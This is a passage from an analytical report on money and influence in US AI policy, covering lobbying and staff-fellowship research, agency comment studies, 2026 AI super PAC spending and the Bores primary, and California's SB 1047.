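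Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, proposed that lobbyists mainly help their allies do more. They give a friendly legislator policy information, political intelligence and labor that the legislator's own staff would otherwise have to supply. In the model, a legislator has several goals and too little staff time to pursue them all, so work on AI takes time away from other issues, such as farming. The lobbyist's help works like a matching grant, because it is only useful if the legislator works on the lobbyist's issue. It reduces the staff time needed to make progress on that issue but doesn't change the legislator's goals. A legislator who opposes the lobbyist's aim therefore has no use for the help.

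Suppose a senator's office has 100 staff hours a week for policy and spends 20 on AI and 80 on farming. A donor-funded fellow adds 40 hours of AI work, which raises the AI total to 60 if the other staff carry on as before. But the senator may decide that AI is well covered and move 10 hours of other people's time to farming, leaving 50 hours for AI and 90 for farming. The donor would then have paid for 40 hours of AI work but increased the total by only 30. The senator could instead put more of the office's own time into AI if the fellow's expertise makes that work easier and more productive.

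The theory predicts that most placed fellows will work for offices already interested in AI, and that those offices' votes and stated positions will hardly change. The offices should instead do more work and do it better, for example by offering more amendments, asking better questions at hearings and making fewer technical mistakes in bills. A study that looked only for changed votes would therefore miss most of the effect, which should be largest in offices that care about AI but have nobody who understands it.

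Later research has generally supported the theory. Serlin and You (2026), writing about trade policy, say that the vote-buying model conflicts with a large body of evidence on how lobbying works. Hall and Miler extended the subsidy idea to Congress's supervision of federal agencies. Challenging an agency takes a lot of work and brings a legislator little reward, so they argue that lobbyists make it easier for sympathetic legislators to intervene. An AI fellow could do the same by reading the technical documents a member needs in order to question the federal AI testing center.

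A donor has less control over this subsidy than a lobbyist has over the usual kind, because the host office assigns the fellow's work. If a senator moves the fellow to farm policy, the donor's money supports that work instead.

The theory also assumes that legislators know what they want. On AI some do not, as Hammond has found when their staff come to him for ideas. A fellow who writes the first memo in such an office could do much to set its direction, since the legislator has no existing view for the fellow to follow. Critics' fear that fellows steer policy is most plausible in these offices.

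A subsidy can do harm even if it changes nobody's mind. If one group of donors can give its allies in Congress extra staff and another cannot, the first group's concerns will get more bills and hearings. Civil-rights and labor advocates could accept Hall and Deardorff's model and still object to who pays for the staff.

### What researchers know about congressional staff

In *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the US House of Representatives* (2017), Jacob Montgomery and Brendan Nyhan tested whether staff have any influence of their own. They followed senior aides who moved between House members' offices from one Congress to the next. If aides only carry out orders, sharing an aide should not make two members more alike. Montgomery and Nyhan found that members connected by such a move were more alike than expected in how they voted and how effectively they advanced legislation.

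This is some of the best evidence that aides take something, perhaps skills, contacts or opinions, from office to office. But members tend to hire from offices like their own, and researchers can adjust for party and past voting more easily than for temperament or ambition. The study also concerns senior aides, and a fellow who reports to one for a year probably has less effect.

For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes asked 101 senior congressional aides to estimate how many of their constituents supported each of five policies, including background checks for gun buyers and limits on carbon dioxide. Many aides' answers were far from estimates based on opinion polls, and aides who relied more on conservative and business groups for policy information were further off.

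An office that gets its AI information from one network of donors, or from one company, could misjudge its voters in the same way. But the survey can't establish that the groups caused the mistakes, since aides who misjudge voters may prefer to deal with groups that share their views. Only about a tenth of the aides the researchers contacted took part. A mistaken belief about constituents also doesn't always change how a legislator votes.

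Neither study isolates the effect of AI fellows, and neither does Founders Pledge's evaluation of Horizon.

### Witnesses at Senate hearings

Testimony raises the same difficulty, because senators choose whom to hear. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) covers six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses testified for a total of 15 hours, on subjects from general rules for AI to election deepfakes and the future of journalism. Leach sorted the recurring ideas into themes and examined how participants used them to argue for some kinds of regulation and against others.

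Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly representing the technology industry, and argues that they shaped the senators' basic understanding of what AI is and where it is heading. In Leach's account, that understanding made some forms of regulation look impractical or even anti-American. This is close to the agenda-setting that Wei's interviewees named most often.

At the first three hearings, five of the nine witnesses worked for OpenAI, IBM, Anthropic, Microsoft or Nvidia, and the other four were academics. Four witnesses at the last hearing had worked at technology companies or sat on their boards, but came to criticize the industry. The balance among the witnesses therefore depends on whether one counts those four as industry representatives or as critics.

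At the first hearing, in May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed that the government license powerful AI models. Four months later the subcommittee's two leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a plan that included licensing. Altman may have influenced them, and he may well have made the idea more respectable, but he was not the only possible source. Gary Marcus, an academic and frequent critic of OpenAI, had also called for a new agency at that hearing. Congress never passed the plan, so Altman's testimony did not change the law even if it persuaded both senators.

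Leach's method can show which ideas dominated the hearings, but not what the senators would have believed if they had invited 21 other people. Some evidence also suggests that politicians look for experts who support them. Tran and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Alexander Furnas and two co-authors, which examined the research that congressional committees and think tanks use. Those aligned with different parties relied on largely different scientific papers, and only 5% of the papers were cited by both sides.

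### The evidence in comments to agencies

Written comments are easier to study than private advice because agencies publish most of them. Tran and colleagues used them to examine information capture, the theory that companies gain control over regulators by supplying so much complex technical material that nobody else can keep up. If that happens in AI policy, company comments should contain a lot of technical evidence.

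Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, for terms such as "large language model" and found 208 results. They kept 40 dockets, which are collections of documents about one proposed rule or request for information. Each docket was strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. The 40 dockets came from ten agencies and had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers then removed comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, along with copies from mass campaigns and files without readable text, which left 2,664 comments.

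To find the evidence cited in the comments, the researchers first marked up 101 documents by hand, which gave them 4,813 example citations. They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, extract citations from every comment, with separate instructions for links, footnotes and reference lists. Checked against the hand-marked documents, the model found between 81% and 90% of the citations, and about four-fifths of what it extracted was correct. The researchers sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. They applied fixed rules first, then used an AI model with web search, and had people classify the sources the model was unsure about.

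Longer comments contain more citations, so Tran and colleagues used a statistical model to compare comments of equal length. The model also accounted for some organizations commenting more often and some dockets attracting more evidence. In a comment of typical length, a business made about 4.01 citations, and a civil-society organization made 2.32 times as many, or about 9.3. The figures for other types of commenter are calculated the same way.

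| Commenter | Rate compared with business | Citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil-society organization | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |

The differences among universities, civil-society organizations, government bodies and trade associations are small enough to be due to chance. The civil-society category can include safety-oriented nonprofits as well as civil-rights and consumer groups, so the figures do not show which of these two camps supplies more evidence.

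The groups also cited different kinds of sources. Businesses relied mostly on websites. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate, and trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the business rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write informally and leave the legal argument to their trade associations. If so, comparing nonprofits with companies alone underestimates the evidence that industry as a whole gives regulators.

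More than half of the commenters cited their own organization's work at least once, but 38 of them (5%) made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations (55%). Thirteen of the 38 were civil-society organizations, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations. An official who reads one of their comments may find dozens of sources, most of them produced by the organization that submitted it. Critics of Coefficient Giving have a similar concern about fellows and think tanks that share a funder, but in these comments the shared origin is usually visible on the page.

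Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone do not seem to be a means of information capture. That is reasonable for the density of evidence, but the theory also concerns volume. In their results, a comment twice as long contains about 2.4 times as many citations, so a company that writes twice as much would match a typical civil-society organization's number of citations. The study also excludes reports and articles appended to comments, which a company might use to overwhelm an agency with information.

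Tran and colleagues also describe civil-society organizations as "honest brokers", who widen the range of options before officials, and businesses as "issue advocates", who narrow it. Citation counts cannot show this, because a group can cite 50 studies that all support the same option, and a company can describe a real engineering problem without citing anyone. The researchers acknowledge that they did not record which options a comment endorsed or how it used its sources.

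They also could not measure influence, because many of the 40 dockets have not led to a regulation. An agency may accept a company's four citations and ignore a university's ten, so the counts show only what officials had available to read. Finding out what officials did with that material requires comparing proposed rules with final ones.

### From comments to rules

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee made that comparison for about 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006). They found that agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but not in the direction other commenters wanted, and that the rules changed more when a larger share of the comments came from business. Two earlier studies had found little sign that business had disproportionate influence, so the question was not settled. Still, these results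 fit poorly with the idea that whoever supplies the most evidence has the most influence. If businesses cite less evidence and still get more of what they want, their influence must have other sources, such as practical knowledge of an industry, good lawyers or the threat of a lawsuit.

The rules in that study date from the 1990s and early 2000s and do not concern AI. Agreement between comments and rule changes is also hard to interpret here. An agency may change a rule because a company pointed out a real mistake, or because its own staff noticed the mistake while the comments were coming in.

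Alexander Love looked for the influence of comments in the documents that accompany final rules, where agencies discuss the comments they received. He covered 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. According to a summary by Tran and colleagues, about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love's explanation is that agencies acknowledge comments to protect their rules in court while keeping control of the policy.

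The law encourages agencies to respond to comments, because an agency that ignores significant ones can lose in court. About a decade ago, the Supreme Court described responding as a procedural duty in its own right, according to *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*. An agency therefore has a legal reason to mention a company's 80-page comment even if it learned nothing from it. When an advocacy group tells donors that an agency cited its comment, the citation shows only that the agency's officials or lawyers read it.

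The remaining third of citations did come with a change, so comments can have some effect. *When Will They Listen?*, a study published by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, looked at rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, while requests to change the substance succeeded much less often. Agencies gave their longest answers to legal objections but rarely changed the policy in response. The 42% figure counts issues and Love's counts citations, but both suggest that agencies respond to comments far more often than they make changes because of them.

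Good evidence may still help. Kinnard's *Why Comment?* (2026) examines comments that members of Congress sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission about its proposed rules between 2010 and 2022. The commission was no more responsive to committee chairs and members of the majority party than to others, but it responded more to higher-quality comments. According to an interview published by the Niskanen Center, a think tank, one researcher has also found that agencies are especially likely to change rules when comments come from coalitions of different kinds of organizations. The joint letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation organized in April 2026 came from such a coalition, but it went to congressional appropriators, who have no duty to answer.

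Much of the influence probably happens before the comment period opens. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) reviews research in which organized groups had extensive influence both before and during the comment period. By the time an agency publishes a proposal, officials have often met the affected companies and settled the main choices. A company that got what it wanted by then may send only a short, polite comment, which would look like a lack of effort in Tran's data.

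### Comments and the AI Action Plan

The largest set of comments on American AI policy came in early 2025, when the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan and received 10,068 responses. For *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of them closely and used a language model to sort the rest by type of sender and general outlook. Carvão is a former IBM executive who now invests in technology companies.

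| Group | Comments |
|---|---|
| Sixteen large technology companies | 16 |
| Smaller technology companies and investors | 249 |
| Everyone else, labeled "civil society" | 9,318 |
| Discarded as off-topic, unserious or too vague | 485 |

The last label is misleading, because it covers private individuals, universities, trade associations and companies such as PepsiCo as well as nonprofits. Still, the three found clear differences. Companies stressed American leadership and light regulation, and many wanted federal law to override state law. Advocacy groups asked for bias audits, public oversight and ways for people to challenge decisions. Among the companies, OpenAI and Meta wanted speed, IBM and Microsoft wanted voluntary standards, and Anthropic wanted mandatory tests for dangers to national security. The senders of 463 of the comments made no detailed proposal but strongly opposed the direction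 of AI development, often because they regarded training on copyrighted work as theft.

The paper came out in June 2025, a month before the plan, so it records what people asked for but not whether they got it. An Engadget journalist concluded in *Everyone's a loser in Trump's AI Action Plan* that the administration seemed ready to give the leading AI companies nearly everything they had asked for except copyright exemptions. The consumer group Public Knowledge called the plan a handout to powerful companies, but said that some of the experts' messages had clearly reached the White House, including support for work on evaluating AI systems.

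Companies and investors sent fewer than 3% of the comments, so the plan would have looked very different if officials had decided by the number of comments. But the companies' success does not show that their comments worked. In January 2025, before anyone had commented, President Trump ordered his staff to write a plan that would remove barriers to American leadership in AI. The companies knew what he wanted and could present their own wishes in his terms. Their comments could have affected particular items, but hardly the general direction.

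The most careful comparison of the comments with the plan is *AI in every home*, in which IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, analyzed 755 comments from organizations. Many commenters asked for cooperation between government and business, and the plan provides for it. The plan goes further than commenters suggested on building data centers and chip factories, promising faster permits, partly through weaker environmental rules. A proposal that goes beyond what commenters requested probably came partly from the administration's own aims, or from conversations outside the comment process.

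An earlier consultation had a different result. In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, asked whether the government should restrict AI models that anyone can download and run. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) counted 326 comments, 74% from individuals and 9% from companies, and concluded that officials had not been responsive to them. Yet the agency's report that July advised against immediate restrictions, as many commenters wanted. The agency may have listened to the comments without saying so, or reached the same conclusion on its own.

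California left a better record. A group of experts advising the state on the most advanced AI systems published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses. Academics, businesses and nonprofits each sent at least a quarter of them. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), summarizes the criticisms and explains how the group dealt with them, so readers can compare the two versions and see the stated reasons for the changes. The group did not say who made each criticism, so readers cannot tell from the summary whether a company or an advocacy group was more persuasive.

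### How to measure a fellow's effect

Congressional fellowships offer something close to the comparison researchers need, between offices that get a fellow and similar offices that don't. Many more offices want fellows than get them, and some of those that miss out must be almost as interested in the subject as those that succeed.

A program could use these near misses by flipping a coin when a fellow has offers from two similar offices and would be happy with either. Over many pairs, the offices that got a fellow and those that didn't would then differ, on average, only by chance. If a program refused to flip a coin, researchers could compare each fellow's first choice with a close second. That comparison would be weaker, because the fellow may have preferred an office for the very reason that it was about to introduce an important bill.

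Researchers would then follow both groups of offices for a year or two. Suppose the winners go from two AI bills and amendments a year to five, while the losers go from two to four. The winners gained three and the losers two, so the fellows account for one extra bill or amendment a year. Researchers who looked only at the winners would credit the fellows with all three.

Before the fellows arrive, each office should also write down its positions on a few disputed questions, such as licensing, chip exports and state AI laws. If the offices that win a fellow mainly do more of what they already wanted, the fellow has worked as a subsidy, whereas if they adopt positions that the losing offices do not, the fellow has probably persuaded someone. Counting bills on other subjects would show whether the extra AI work displaced other work, as many civil-rights and labor advocates fear. Outside experts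 could also judge the quality of the bills without knowing which offices had fellows.

The main obstacle is the small number of placements. A simple comparison needs about 63 offices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate effect (half a standard deviation across offices). Horizon has far fewer placements in Congress, so several programs would have to pool theirs over some years. An office that did not get a fellow might also take one from another program, or borrow ideas from the bill of an office that did, and either would make the effect look smaller than it is.

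Researchers could not use random assignment to study the federal AI testing center or the White House, because there is only one of each. They would have to compare dated drafts, find out who proposed each change, and ask the officials what they would have written without those proposals.

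## Campaign and lobbying money in AI policy

Published totals for money in AI politics often combine spending with different purposes. Companies and nonprofits pay lobbyists to talk to officials about bills. Super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates, mostly buy advertisements. Foundations pay for research, training and salaries. A group can have a lot of one kind of money and little of another, so a comparison that counts only one kind can make either side look dominant.

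### What the public can see

| Kind of money | What the law makes public | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying | A quarterly total, with the subjects and bills | How much went to each subject, and which officials the lobbyists met |
| Super PACs | Donors, and spending for or against each candidate | The people behind a donor that is a nonprofit or a shell company |
| Advocacy nonprofits, or 501(c)(4)s | Yearly income and spending, and ads that urge people to elect or defeat a candidate | Most donors |
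| Foundation grants | Recipients and amounts, often a year or more later | Individuals who give through donor-advised funds |

Spending on AI lobbying is hard to measure, mainly because companies' reported totals are not broken down by subject. Meta reported more than $26 million of federal lobbying in 2025, but that total also covers privacy, children's safety and antitrust. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell little besides AI, each reported about $3 million, up from $1.8 million and $0.7 million respectively the year before. Any industry-wide figure, such as the $130 million that Bloomberg Government gave for 2025, depends on how much of the spending by companies like Meta the analyst assigns to AI.

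Spending on AI lobbying by civil-society groups is even harder to total, because the AFL-CIO and the American Civil Liberties Union lobby on dozens of subjects and each report a single figure for all of them. Safety-oriented groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation work on little besides AI, but their lobbying reports omit most of what AI-safety donors fund. Coefficient Giving's grants to the think tank CSET totaled $97 million by 2021, about 16 times what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on lobbying in 2025. That ratio would be a poor measure of influence, because CSET spent the money over several years on research into many technologies, and the companies' lobbying reports exclude most of the cost of their policy staff.

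### Leading the Future and Public First

Two election spending networks campaigned on opposite sides of AI regulation in 2025 and 2026. One of them, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 and supports light federal rules that override state laws. One of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, was also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, according to Fortune (2025).

Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026) reports that Leading the Future's main committee had received $125.79 million by October 29, 2026. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, gave $50 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. Four people and one firm therefore supplied 99% of the money. OpenAI has stressed that it is independent of the group, though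 its global policy chief reportedly helped conceive it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Its founders are former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat who is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Chris Stewart, a Republican. Public First wants stricter rules for AI developers and opposes overriding state laws. The nonprofit at its center, Public First Action, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Amodei personally gave the network another $1 million.

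Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, for The Intercept, that Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending the company's money on elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's gift for general advertising about AI policy and save its other donors' money for campaigns. It does not have to disclose who those donors are.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
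|---|---|---|
| Committee for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Committee for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Largest known donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, the Brockmans | Anthropic |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

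The last two rows come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published soon after the election.

A network with a committee for each party can praise opposite things to different voters. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative group Bellingcat. Leading the Future funded an ad saying that Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, had "fought back against MAGA", and another calling Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also supported or criticized President Trump depending on the audience. Ads from both networks often did not mention AI, so a vote for one of these candidates is weak evidence of the voter's views on AI regulation.

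Some of the activity does not appear as election spending. Build American AI confirmed that it was spending over $5 million on ads about the benefits of data centers in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas, but the ads endorsed no candidate. Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes The Intercept's findings. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

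The donors gave more to parties and other campaigns than to AI committees. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to help Republicans, and that the Brockmans gave $50 million. These sums may include their gifts to Leading the Future. Not all of this should be counted as AI money, since rich people have many reasons to support a party. But a donor who wants the president's attention may get more of it by giving a large sum to his party than by spending on a House race.

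### Where the election money went

Sledge's analysis, published on October 29, five days before the election, compared federal election records with independent ratings of how competitive each race was. The two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, had spent $50.7 million on primaries, and only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and Public First had spent $1.1 million, according to HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter that summarized the analysis.

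Late spending raised the totals but did not change the pattern much. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The exception was a South Carolina race, where American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC with close links to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million to help the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

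AI super PACs of all kinds had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats by election day, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). South Carolina alone accounted for about 6% of that total, so the final share for contested races was probably a little above The Intercept's figure of 5%.

White's $79 million is well below the two networks' own totals, which add up to $117 million. White counted spending on particular federal candidates, while the networks' totals can also include state races, general advertising and transfers to other committees. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the Florida governor's race, and Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, a California state senator running for Congress.

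An article on the Israeli news site ynet, *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), gives a narrower count of $44.4 million for supporters of AI regulation and $27.9 million for the industry side. By either count, the side that wanted stricter rules spent more on the midterms than the industry side. Its largest known donor was an AI company, so the contest was not simply between companies and the public.

Campaign-finance experts told Sledge that the networks did so little in November because the industry had realized how unpopular it was. Leading the Future said it had focused on primaries because money does more there to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. The spending record would look much the same either way, but the donors' behavior suggests that at least some of the retreat was unplanned. Brockman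 backed out of giving another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. Another major donor, the investor Ron Conway, said in October that he would not give again, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The Alex Bores primary

The employees were reacting to a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, was running for the seat of Jerry Nadler, who was retiring. Leading the Future made Bores its first target and spent a little over $8 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Other counts of the spending for Bores range from $13.2 million to $19 million, perhaps because only some include allied groups. The Intercept put the two networks' total spending on the race at $21.3 million, more than two-fifths of everything they had spent on primaries.

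Bores lost on June 23. With 85% of the vote counted, his Assembly colleague Micah Lasher had 39.1%, Bores 35%, and Jack Schlossberg 11%.

The attack ads may have changed the result. Bores lost to Lasher by about four points, so he would have won if slightly more than one in twenty of Lasher's voters had switched to him. Eight million dollars of advertising could plausibly sway that many people in a primary, where voters cannot just choose their usual party.

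Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg all endorsed Lasher, and a super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent $10 million on his behalf. Bores had almost twice as much outside money as his opponents if only the two AI networks are counted. With the Bloomberg-backed super PAC included, outside groups spent about $18 million against Bores or for Lasher, compared with about $15 million for Bores. The spending on the two sides may have roughly canceled out, in which case the endorsements may have decided the close race.

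Many observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by letting him run as an enemy of the AI industry. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He has an obvious reason to think so, but the attacks also brought in money for him. Without Leading the Future, Public First would have had less reason to spend $15 million on a candidate for one House seat.

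No poll or experiment can now distinguish between these explanations, but even under the one most favorable to Leading the Future, its victory was limited. The industry may have kept an unusually knowledgeable advocate of regulation out of Congress without gaining a vote, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Public First's defeat was clearer, since it spent more on Bores than on any other candidate and he lost. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) that Public First's side had wanted to be able to say "they elected a vocal AI regulation champion".

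### Why a high win rate proves little

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%. This difference doesn't show that Leading the Future spent its money better, as a simple example illustrates.

A super PAC can report a high win rate even if its ads moved no votes. If it backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning without its help and eight who each have a 50% chance, on average 38 of the first group and four of the second would win. That is 42 victories in 48 races, a win rate of 88%.

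A second super PAC backs 16 candidates in even races, and its ads raise each one's chance of winning from 50% to 62.5%. Ten of them win. That is a win rate of only 63%, but two of the ten would not have been elected to Congress without the ads.

The crypto industry's results closely resemble the first case. A Fairshake spokesman told a newsletter that the network had supported the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, used a slightly different total and grouped the races by competitiveness. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million the network spent went to candidates who lost.

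Even a good record in close races would not prove that the money worked, because a skilled strategist might be good at spotting candidates who are about to win. Big victories do not prove it either. Al Olszewski told the Los Angeles Times "I got crushed" after he lost a Republican primary in Montana in which a Leading the Future committee spent $877,000 supporting his opponent. But he lost by 30 points, so his opponent would very likely have won without the ads.

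A winning candidate may also ignore the donor's wishes. After Leading the Future put $2 million toward promoting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, he came out in favor of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. McAdams, one of the group's top beneficiaries in Congress, called for "federal guardrails" on AI.

### What research on campaign money finds

Political scientists have mostly found that extra campaign spending moves fewer votes than candidates and donors expect. The effect is hard to measure because strong candidates attract money and would usually do better than weak ones anyway. In *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending*, the economist Steven Levitt (1994) tried to get around this by studying House races in which the same two candidates had faced each other more than once. Each candidate's appeal should stay about the same between races,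 while spending changes. Levitt found that spending had a very small effect on the result.

Field experiments support the same conclusion for general elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2018) combined 49 experiments in which campaigns contacted some voters and not others. The best estimate of the average effect on vote choice was zero. By November, most voters already know which party they prefer and have heard plenty about the candidates. Campaigns could change people's minds in primaries, where party labels give no guidance. Most of these experiments tested mail, phone calls and visits. Studies of television ads, however, have found modest effects, especially in less prominent races.

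The November results fit this research. Democrats took at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most Republicans in close races lost, whether Leading the Future or Public First supported them. If AI money had decided these races, Republicans backed by one network should have done better than those backed by the other. A strong national swing toward Democrats explains the results better, and it was enough to defeat Graham in a state that Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier.

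Still, the elections were a weak test of AI money's influence. The networks spent little in close November races, and their spending was not randomly assigned. White's figures on crypto cover much larger sums and are more discouraging for donors. Crypto super PACs spent $64 million on the Ohio Senate race to keep Democrat Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won.

Research on what donors get from politicians is more mixed. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, 2003) reviewed dozens of studies of whether contributions change legislators' votes. About three-quarters of the estimates showed no significant effect or an effect opposite to the one expected. Legislators' parties, beliefs and voters explained far more of how they voted.

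*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016) reports an experiment that Kalla and Broockman ran with an advocacy group. The group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings, and each request described the attendees, at random, as either local constituents or local campaign donors. Senior officials were three to four times more likely to attend when they expected donors.

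This gives Leading the Future a sensible reason to support candidates in safe seats. They will be in office next year, and a grateful member may take a call about a bill. Access is especially useful to a group that wants to stop legislation, since a bill has to pass both chambers and usually needs 60 votes in the Senate. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, also pointed to the 60-vote requirement after the election. Public First needs its allies to pass something, so the same access is probably worth less to it. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed any decision, and super PAC support is a less direct gift than the donations mentioned in it.

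### The threat of spending

A super PAC can also influence lawmakers without spending money for or against them. Suppose ten senators are considering sponsoring an AI safety bill, and a super PAC tells them it will spend $5 million against any sponsor. Six decide not to sponsor the bill. The super PAC then spends $20 million against the other four and fails to defeat any of them, but its threat has still deterred most of the potential sponsors.

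Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan (2013) formalized this argument in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*. In their model, an interest group can offer to help a politician who cooperates and threaten to help the opponent of one who does not. If the threat works, the group does not have to carry it out, so its publicly recorded spending understates its influence. This is possible in the model, but measuring it requires finding lawmakers who changed their behavior because of a threat that was never carried out.

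AI donors had a recent example in Fairshake, a network that publicly took credit after Brown lost his Senate seat in 2024. White thinks much of its power in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of being next. Critics say Leading the Future wanted the same effect. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for stricter technology laws, said the group had tried to "intimidate [lawmakers] into not sticking their necks out", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The group named Bores as a target months before the primary, which fits that description because a warning to other lawmakers has to be public.

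Public First makes the threat less frightening. A legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores also saw $15 million spent for him, and may now expect help after an attack. Brown's return also showed that a lawmaker can survive even $64 million in opposing spending. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser at the progressive group Groundwork Collective, predicted that members of Congress would now fear angry voters more than the industry's money. The prediction is reasonable but untested, and it comes from an opponent of the industry.

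Researchers could test whether the threat worked by comparing lawmakers who had reason to fear a costly primary with similar lawmakers who did not. If it worked, the first group should have sponsored fewer AI bills, or weakened the ones they had, after Leading the Future appeared in August 2025, while the second group should not have changed its behavior. Researchers could repeat the comparison in 2028, when Leading the Future says it will spend again. The group had just over $20 million left after the midterms.

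## Advocacy campaigns and the AI laws that passed or failed

The California legislature's published analyses are an unusually good record of who wants a bill. They name the organizations behind it, list supporters and opponents, and explain how amendments changed the text. Readers can use them to trace a set of AI safety proposals from a veto in 2024 to laws in three states by July 2026, and to see which parts were dropped.

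### California's SB 1047

In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organization that promotes it and often helps write it, while its author is a legislator. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund; Encode Justice, now Encode; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on incomes and corporate power. The author was State Senator Scott Wiener, who had published an outline of an AI safety law in September 2023, five months before he introduced SB 1047. The sponsors were helping a legislator who was already interested in AI safety law, as Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying would predict.

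*SB 1047* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024) describes the bill as it stood that June. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and build in a way to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2028, developers would also have needed a certificate from an outside auditor. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of developing the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

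SB 1047 applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. President Biden's 2023 order had used the same threshold to decide which developers had to report to the government. Wiener said the bill drew heavily on that order, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. RAND had helped draft the order's reporting section, though there is no public evidence that it chose the threshold. President Trump revoked the order, but California and New York now use the same threshold in their laws.

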